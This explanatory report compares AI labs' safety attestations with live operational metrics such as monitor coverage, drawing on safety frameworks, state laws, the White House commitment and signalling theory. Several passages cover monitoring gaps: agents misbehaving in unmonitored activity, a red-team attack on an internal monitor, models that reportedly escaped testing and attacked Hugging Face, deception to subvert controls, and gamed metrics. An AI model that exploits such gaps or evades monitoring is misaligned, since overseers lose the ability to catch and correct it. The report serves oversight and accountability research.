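# Attestations and live operational metrics as evidence that an AI lab is safe

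## Two ways a lab can show that it is safe

An AI company can support the claim that it is safe by stating what it does, in safety policies, pledges to governments and reports on new models. It can also publish figures from its own operations, such as how much of its AI systems' activity it checks. Most of the public record so far consists of statements. The figures are newer, and outsiders can draw different conclusions from them than from statements.

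A lab might say on its website, "We monitor our internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour." An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking its own actions, such as running code or editing files. Its behaviour is misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend. An outsider who believes the lab can conclude that some kind of monitoring exists and that people at the lab were willing to say so publicly on the company's behalf. The statement also has some value because the outsider can accuse the lab of a falsehood if the monitoring turns out not to exist. But it doesn't show whether the lab checks a tenth of its agents' activity or nearly all of it, and it would stay on the website even if the monitoring stopped working for a week.

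Now suppose the lab also publishes a daily figure for the share of agent activity that it monitors: 96% on Monday, 95% on Tuesday, 61% on Wednesday. If the agents take a million actions a day, about 40,000 went unchecked on Monday and 390,000 on Wednesday. An outsider can see that something happened and ask what. The figure has weaknesses too. A monitoring system that read every action but never recognised a problem would score 100%. The lab may have left some agents out of the count. And the lab broke no promise when the figure fell to 61%, because it never said what it would do if the number was low. Similarly, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported figures on AI's part in their research, but neither has proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

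### Attestations and operational metrics

The sentence on the website is an attestation, a lab's own statement that it has or follows a given safety practice. The daily percentage is an operational metric, a figure drawn from records of what the lab's systems and staff actually did. The two differ in who produces the evidence, when they produce it, and whether it describes a policy or an event.

Policy staff, lawyers and executives go over the wording of an attestation, and they can choose a vague word where a precise one would be awkward. Software calculates a metric from logs, so nobody chooses the individual figures. But the lab still influences the metric, because it writes the software, decides what counts as "activity" and chooses whether to publish the result.

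The two differ more sharply in timing. An attestation dates from the day it is published and stands until someone revises it, while a metric covers a particular day or month. A metric is live if the lab updates it continuously or at short fixed intervals, rather than preparing it for a publication. The attestation "we monitor our agents" describes a policy and in a sense remains true during an outage, while the metric "61% on Wednesday" describes what happened that day.

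*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) already uses the term "operational metrics" for one of four groups of measures, alongside experiments, staff surveys and organisational data. The operational group covers the time researchers spend on different activities, the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, and the number and severity of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real research. The paper classes the division of computing power between activities as organisational data, but this also comes from records of what happened, so it meets the definition above.

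Attestations range from a single line to a safety framework, which is a developer's published document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. Some attestations describe practices that do not exist yet. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that six companies signed in September 2026 after a roundtable with President Trump. The plan centred on internal controls and independent audits but had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies added a deadline in December. Each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, and a lab could keep them before its team had read any logs.

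"Attestation" also has an unrelated meaning in computer security. In remote attestation, a chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on a machine and signs it with a secret key held in the hardware. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expect. They learn which program is running without having to trust the machine's owner, but not whether the program is any good or whether the owner feeds it complete data. In this report, "attestation" alone means the statement, and the hardware procedure is called "remote attestation".

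### From statement to live feed

Most of the evidence that labs publish falls somewhere between the one-line statement and the daily number.

| Form | Who produces it | When | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge or safety framework | The lab's staff | At publication, until revision | Policy |
| System card | The lab's staff, sometimes with outside testers | At a model's release | Tests of one model, plus policy |
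| One-off evaluation | The lab or an outside tester | Over days or weeks | Events that the tester arranged |
| Certificate | An outside assessor | At inspection, often for a fixed term | Whether a practice met a standard |
| Periodic report | The lab | Every few months | Policy, and events since the last report |
| Live feed | Software running on the lab's records | Continuously or at short intervals | Events |

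A system card is the report that a developer issues with a new model. It usually contains real measurements, but they come from tests and describe the model at one moment. A one-off evaluation can find flaws that a live metric, such as a coverage percentage, would not reveal. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But those attacks cannot establish whether the system was switched on in November.

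Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. They want audit findings to lapse automatically once the key assumptions behind them fail. They also propose periodic deep assessment for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that change fast.

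California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to report on risks from their internal use of AI every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Bank supervisors have long relied on similar regular reports. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) compare a separate periodic report with an extra section in each system card. They prefer the separate report because the extra section, though less work, may leave out internal use that did not feed into the released model.

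A periodic report can include operational metrics. Charnock and colleagues ask for the share of changes to a lab's training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and for the average share of internal computing that went to internally deployed models in the month before publication. Both figures come from records, not live data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* falls at about the same point between an attestation and a live metric, because it gives a snapshot of company figures, including how well people and systems oversee its AI agents' actions.

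The forms do not improve steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A certificate comes from a more independent source than a live feed but is much less current. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may find their proposed reports hard to verify, since a developer could understate its risks and nobody could check. A feed that updates every minute has the same weakness if the lab alone controls it.

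### What there is to measure inside a lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They count companies as developers if they train such models from scratch or significantly extend them.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, often before or without public release. Some researchers use the term only for models that nobody outside the lab can use. Charnock and colleagues also include models sold to the public, because the lab may be using them to write training data or run safety tests.

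A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags suspect behaviour. That activity may include the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer or action. Three quantities describe how well monitoring works. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor reads. The catch rate is the share of bad events in the monitored activity that it flags. Time to detection is how long the lab takes to notice an event. With coverage of 95% and a catch rate of 80%, a lab would catch 76% of bad events, provided that they are no more common in unmonitored activity. They could be more common there if an agent knew which activity was unmonitored and used it to misbehave.

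Live metrics are more practical for AI agents than for most of what regulators watch. Chan and colleagues observe that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. They add that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents, though it is neither practical nor socially acceptable for human staff. A lab that keeps those logs has the raw data for a coverage figure. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls for at least retroactive monitoring, in which companies log internal use so that they can examine it afterwards. This would also produce a coverage figure, but problems would take longer to detect.

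Measures can also be leading or lagging indicators. Leading indicators track conditions that precede harm, such as falling coverage, and lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as an agent sabotaging an experiment. Lagging indicators are appealing because they measure what people fear, but a count of zero could mean either that no harm occurred or that the lab didn't detect it. Chan and colleagues suggest reading measures together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions or a few more defects in AI-written work might be harmless alone, but a rise in both at once would worry them.

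### Breaking "safe" into properties

Neither kind of evidence can test the general claim that a lab is safe. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "safe" is not specific. They divide the risks into deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The imaginary lab's 96% is some evidence about unintended behaviour, but almost none about whether the lab's public chatbot fosters dependence.

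Safety frameworks already make divisions like these, but they differ in where they draw them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve cover measures against misuse of a model after release, eleven cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and only eight set conditions for halting development. Two labs can therefore both truthfully say that they follow their safety frameworks, even if those frameworks require quite different things.

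Delaney and colleagues further break down one property, that an internal model will not do serious harm. A developer can argue that the model lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity. Monitoring figures are evidence about opportunity, and tests of ability are evidence about means. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and they think motive will matter most in the long run. That is a problem for operational metrics, because logs record what an agent did, and somebody has to infer why. The developer then combines the pieces into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

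Labs are not yet close to doing this in a form outsiders can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If that is right, better data alone will not be enough, because labs often make no precise claim that the data could confirm or refute.

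### Risks before release

Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when it can hurt outsiders only after the sale. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the example of a carmaker driving a prototype around its own campus, where a defect can't injure pedestrians on public streets. The essay instead compares AI labs to laboratories that handle pathogens, where a leak can cause harm long before there is a product to sell.

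Labs use models internally for weeks or months before the public hears of them. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Delaney and colleagues, who collect these dates, consider this period risky because internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. They add that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, and that outside testers may not have seen the model at all. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

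In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). A system card published with the finished product comes too late for an event like this, which began during internal testing.

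One remedy is to test earlier. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 METR post, argues that labs should at a minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. But internal models change through short-lived variants and new tools, and small changes add up, so there may be no single moment at which to test. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Mythos Preview's six weeks would fit inside one 90-day interval, so whether a report appeared in that time would depend on the lab's own judgement that something significant had changed. A lab can publish a daily figure without first making that judgement.

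## What labs attest to, and what binds them to it

A lab's staff write a safety framework, the lab publishes it and later declares that it complied, and a regulator, court or journalist may then compare that declaration with what happened. Only after these stages can anyone penalise the lab for breaking the framework. The attestation can be false, because the lab did not do what it described, or empty, because almost any conduct would satisfy the wording. Any reader of a published framework can look for empty statements, but finding a false one usually takes someone with access to the lab.

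### Promising to have a policy

Most of today's frameworks stem from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies promised governments that they would publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that published a framework and six that did not, despite the promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Checking this took no special access because the frameworks were supposed to be public.

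The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, mostly concerns the labs' internal practices. Duball reports that the companies agreed to adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and to have an independent board committee review progress. In December they added dates. Besides the monitoring team and the auditor, Stan lists a roadmap for technical safety controls, also due by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders can see whether a roadmap appears, but not whether anyone follows the internal standards.

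The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues American companies for deceptive claims.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. One is who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Under the accord, the committee of the lab's own board oversees the auditors, according to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026).

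### What the published frameworks commit labs to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, checked the twelve published frameworks for firm commitments. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyberattacks. They scored every framework on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider".

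The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap between the median and this imaginary developer is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the imaginary developer scores 75%. Banking and aviation have long used board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so labs could adopt them without inventing anything. In risk analysis, the imaginary developer scores only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet.

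The benchmark is deliberately aspirational and AI risk management is young, so a score of 18% for a framework does not mean that the lab is 18% safe. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. More importantly, the study scores labs' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more of a company's conduct, Meta scored 5% and DeepMind 20%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies with weaker models are under less pressure to carry out what they write.

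The evidence that the frameworks are vague is harder to dismiss. All twelve score below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. They typically use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most hedge their promises to pause development with phrases like "as appropriate". The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system is 6%, because labs tend to describe research they hope to do.

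The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, gives similar examples in its comparison of 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind refers to a published scale of security levels but does not specify how it will reach them, because it expects the measures to "evolve substantially". OpenAI gives only illustrative examples of its safeguards. Promises like these would be hard to break, so an outsider learns little from hearing that a lab kept them.

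### Rewriting the promise

A lab can also change its framework, and two did so while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it described as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced the dates with "historical rates" and removed the factor of two. Version 2.0 also listed the evidence that DeepMind would use to monitor its models after release. The list included "statistics about our intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes", one of the few references to operational metrics in a framework. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring".

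xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. In February it committed to have outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August the commitment to outside testing had disappeared, and xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Stelling and colleagues cannot tell whether these changes reflect learning or retreat, because the companies did not clearly justify them. The companies may even have strengthened their internal practices while simplifying the public text. In February 2026 Anthropic made a bigger change, dropping its commitment to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety conditions, but it published a long explanation of why it thought this was right. The new promise is weaker, but critics can examine the reasons for it. One argument for flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort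 risk assessment. If a finding of high risk forces a lab to stop work, its staff have a motive to find low risk.

### When the law enforces a lab's own words

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, so each lab decides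 how to handle the topics it must report on.

Large developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a silent rewrite like those of 2025 would now break the law. The justification does not need anyone's approval.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so only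 the lab's employees and a few state officials could spot a false one, not journalists or researchers.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have to report an escape like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face only if it hurt someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved that kind of deception.

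A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for a prohibited statement, or for breaking the framework, is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading labs the share is much smaller.

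The law penalises labs for breaking their own promises but lets them decide how much to promise, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would legally count as violating a framework that leaves so much to the lab's discretion.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on one template. New York sets stricter deadlines, requiring developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

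Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets the same incident deadlines and fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the law takes effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, unless they agree on another schedule with it.

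No earlier American law requires such an audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted one in the California and New York laws too, but neither law kept it. The law firm Akerman concluded that those two states do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. In Illinois, the auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and will describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

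The audit will help more with false statements than with empty ones, because a lab that promised little can pass easily. Its effects may reach beyond Illinois. Latham & Watkins expects nearly every developer covered in California or New York to be covered in Illinois too, if it develops, deploys or operates a model there. An audit report that describes a developer's deviation from its framework would give the other states' attorneys general a starting point for an investigation.

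#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. In return, they are presumed to comply with the relevant articles of the Act.

The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), it can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. The Commission can therefore check a lab's statement now, without waiting for an audit in 2028.

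Martino Lena complains that the Commission still has to enforce definitions that the labs largely write themselves. The Code names the steps at which a developer must disclose information but lets the developer decide what is relevant. Some of the Code's wording is no firmer than the frameworks'. One measure that the Future of Life Institute quotes requires "appropriate" mitigations to ensure that risks are "acceptable".

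#### Which instruments require what

Labs can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside body checks that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for reviewing risks. The certificate covers that management system, not the behaviour of any particular model.

| Instrument | Status | Statement | Operational figure | Outside check |
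|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, May 2024 | Safety framework | None fixed | None fixed |
| White House Joint Commitment | Voluntary, deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Roadmap for safety controls | None announced | Auditor that the lab hires |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certificate | Management policies | Chosen by the company | Certification body |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | None | None required |
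| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | None | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus an annual disclosure statement | None | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission powers since 2 August 2026 | Framework and technical documentation | Largely left to the developer | Commission can demand documents and test models |

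The column for operational figures is nearly empty. A lab could comply with all three state laws without telling anyone what share of its agents' activity it monitors.

### Kept and broken commitments

There is much less evidence about whether labs keep their promises than about what they promise. Stelling and colleagues explain that without an independent audit, outsiders can't tell which labs follow through, so a lab with strong practices and sparse documents looks worse to them than one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. In most known failures, something that should have been public was missing.

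xAI supplies the plainest one. It had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also performed above thresholds for cyberattack ability that xAI had included in a draft of its framework. The final version, published in August, did not contain those thresholds. xAI did not break a final promise by dropping them, but the draft gave outsiders something to hold against the model, and the final version took it away.

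Failures inside a lab become public only if someone there discloses them. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to company emails the newspaper had seen, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

SB 53 gives such employees some protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Breaking the framework is a violation of the law, so an employee can report that too, but reporting a breach works better when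 the framework is precise. If the lab promised continuous monitoring, an engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a week can report a breach, whereas if it promised "appropriate" monitoring, the engineer has to argue that the gap was inappropriate.

Private citizens have fewer options, because they can't sue for SB 53's penalties. After the Hugging Face attack, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that they rely on a computer fraud law and also cite SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

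A lab can also act against the spirit of a pledge without breaking it. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Lena accepts that Anthropic could have made both decisions in good faith, but an outsider can't learn much from the later pledge about how the company made the earlier decision.

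### The case for attestation

Attestations have uses beyond public relations. They do some things that live metrics do badly, and a regulator that relied on metrics alone would miss a great deal.

Attestations can explain a decision. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model sometimes refused dangerous requests. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, since it risks overstating the danger instead of missing it, but a reader who saw only the final score would not know about it. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and stated that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A chart of declining monitorability would have shown the problem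 but not what OpenAI intended to do about it. Martino Lena, who gives both examples, objects that labs present such choices as if they were technical findings. He wants the EU to list the points at which labs must disclose them, which would mean more attestation, in a better form.

Statements also adapt quickly. A lab can describe a new danger in its framework as soon as its staff understand it, whereas a metric needs someone to decide what to count and build the software to do it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53 for this adaptability. It argues that if governments fix detailed rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Because the labs have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. (One contributor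 to the report has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.)

Companies can revise their own frameworks, and in both of the revisions that Stelling and colleagues tracked closely, the company loosened its commitments. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain no commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three barely mention it. OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for this in an early version of its framework but later dropped the promise. Verification is also still weak in California, because SB 53 requires companies to report to the state but doesn't require an audit.

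Another argument for written promises is that they create a record. The missing model card for Grok 4 became evidence against xAI because xAI had promised to share its results. Without that promise, critics could only have said that publishing a card would have been good practice. SB 53 makes the record more valuable by making misleading claims subject to a fine, and it makes employees' evidence more useful by giving them a public text to compare with what they saw. These benefits depend on precise wording. A court or a journalist can use "We will publish evaluation results with each release", whereas "we may share information as appropriate" mainly helps the lab defend itself.

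Finally, a lab can attest to a safeguard without revealing how it works, whereas a detailed live feed could help an attacker. In the earlier example, a thief or a misbehaving agent with internet access could see from the fall to 61% coverage when the lab was watching least. California recognizes the same concern and lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

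But secrecy can't explain most of the vagueness. Labs have the strongest reasons to be secretive about how they secure their model weights, yet their frameworks are most specific on this topic. A developer that copied its peers' best provisions would score 74% on these security measures, compared with 40% on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues think labs write better security commitments because they can borrow from established cybersecurity practice.

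Labs have written precise commitments on other subjects too. G42 promises an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. None of these promises reveals a secret or requires new science, and if a company broke one, an auditor or employee could point to the exact sentence.

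## How far a statement or a figure should change an outsider's belief

A precise promise gives an auditor or an employee something to check, but most outsiders see only that the lab made it. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely a less careful lab would have been to make the same promise. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, quantifies this and applies equally to a coverage figure or a year without incidents.

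The rule uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3.

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if safe) / P(evidence if unsafe)

The prior odds are the outsider's odds that the lab is safe before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a safe lab would produce the evidence divided by the probability that an unsafe lab would. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the outsider's odds should not change.

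### A worked example

Suppose an outsider starts out 50% confident that a lab is safe, meaning that it would catch most serious misbehaviour by its AI agents. The table uses invented percentages for how many safe and unsafe labs would produce each piece of evidence. The last two columns are calculated using the rule.

| Evidence | Safe labs | Unsafe labs | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the lab produces it | Belief if it doesn't |
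|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation: "We monitor our agents" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Metric: coverage above 95% all quarter | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| The same metric, with gaming | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% | 33% |

The attestation should barely change an outsider's belief that a lab is safe, because almost any lab, safe or unsafe, would make it. Passing the metric should change that belief much more, but only while most unsafe labs fail it. Gaming the metric means improving the reported figure without improving the property it stands for. If gaming lets 80% of unsafe labs pass, a pass is only slightly stronger evidence than the attestation, even though safe labs pass as often as before.

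When nearly every lab makes a statement, an outsider learns more from a lab's silence than from a statement. By this reasoning, outsiders may have learned more about the six companies that promised a framework in Seoul but did not publish one than about the twelve that published theirs.

An outsider's final belief also depends on their starting belief. A sceptic who starts at 10% should move only to 25% on seeing the ungamed metric. Ten attestations as weak as the one in the table would together raise belief from 50% to 63% if they were independent. But a lab whose staff can write one can usually write all ten, so ten from the same lab should usually raise belief by less.

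*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. If a team's attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it works on 90% of both, a failed attempt leaves the odds unchanged, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a test is informative. Likewise, a metric on which good labs score well is uninformative if bad labs score equally well.

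Nobody knows the real percentages for labs, because there are only a dozen or so to study and no agreed list of which are safe. The rule is still useful because an outsider who applies it has to estimate how often an unsafe lab would pass, a step that is easy to forget when looking at an impressive number.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, whether true or false, and the receiver can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. In their model, the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies, and messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the message is no more informative than "babbling"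 if their interests are directly opposed.

A lab and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the lab also wants to release its models and reassure its investors. An outsider might therefore believe a broad statement from the lab but not a precise one without evidence. If everyone believed any lab that claimed 96% coverage, a lab with 90% coverage would claim 96% too. This may be one reason frameworks are vague, though lawyers' caution is a simpler explanation.

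Most real statements expose the speaker to some penalty if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where senders can stay silent but can't lie. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) place two kinds of American company report on this continuum. The penalty for lying in an 8-K, the form on which companies report major events, is large because others can partly verify what it says. The penalty for lying in an earnings forecast may be smaller because "safe harbor" rules give forecasts some legal protection. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may similarly reduce the penalty for false statements labs make about their frameworks.

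A lab's expected penalty for lying is roughly the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a lab sees a 10% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, its expected fine is $100,000, which is small beside the value of releasing a frontier model on time. Concern for reputation can also discourage lying. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a sender may be more honest over repeated dealings to build credibility. Labs have a reputation to protect because they publish often and have few competitors, but a false statement damages it only if someone finds out.

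### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can be informative even when nobody can verify what it is supposed to show. In Spence's example, an employer can't tell workers who produce 1 unit from workers who produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Education adds nothing to output, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

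If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, more productive workers gain by getting educated, because they keep 1.25 after costs instead of 1. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5, so they don't, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If the requirement drops to 0.8 units, less productive workers would keep 1.2 by meeting it. Everyone then gets educated, and the employer can no longer use education to tell the groups apart.

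A signal can distinguish better workers from worse ones when it is harder for the worse ones to send. An expensive certificate doesn't distinguish safer labs from less safe ones if every lab can get it at the same price. High monitoring coverage can, because a lab that already records and checks its agents' actions can report it with little effort, while a lab that doesn't must first build the system or fake the number.

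A signal weakens when it becomes easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) shows this for senders who use AI. The help can save the weaker sender more effort than the stronger one, until both produce work of the same quality and the receiver can't tell them apart. Long, polished safety documents may already be losing value in this way, since any lab can have a model draft one.

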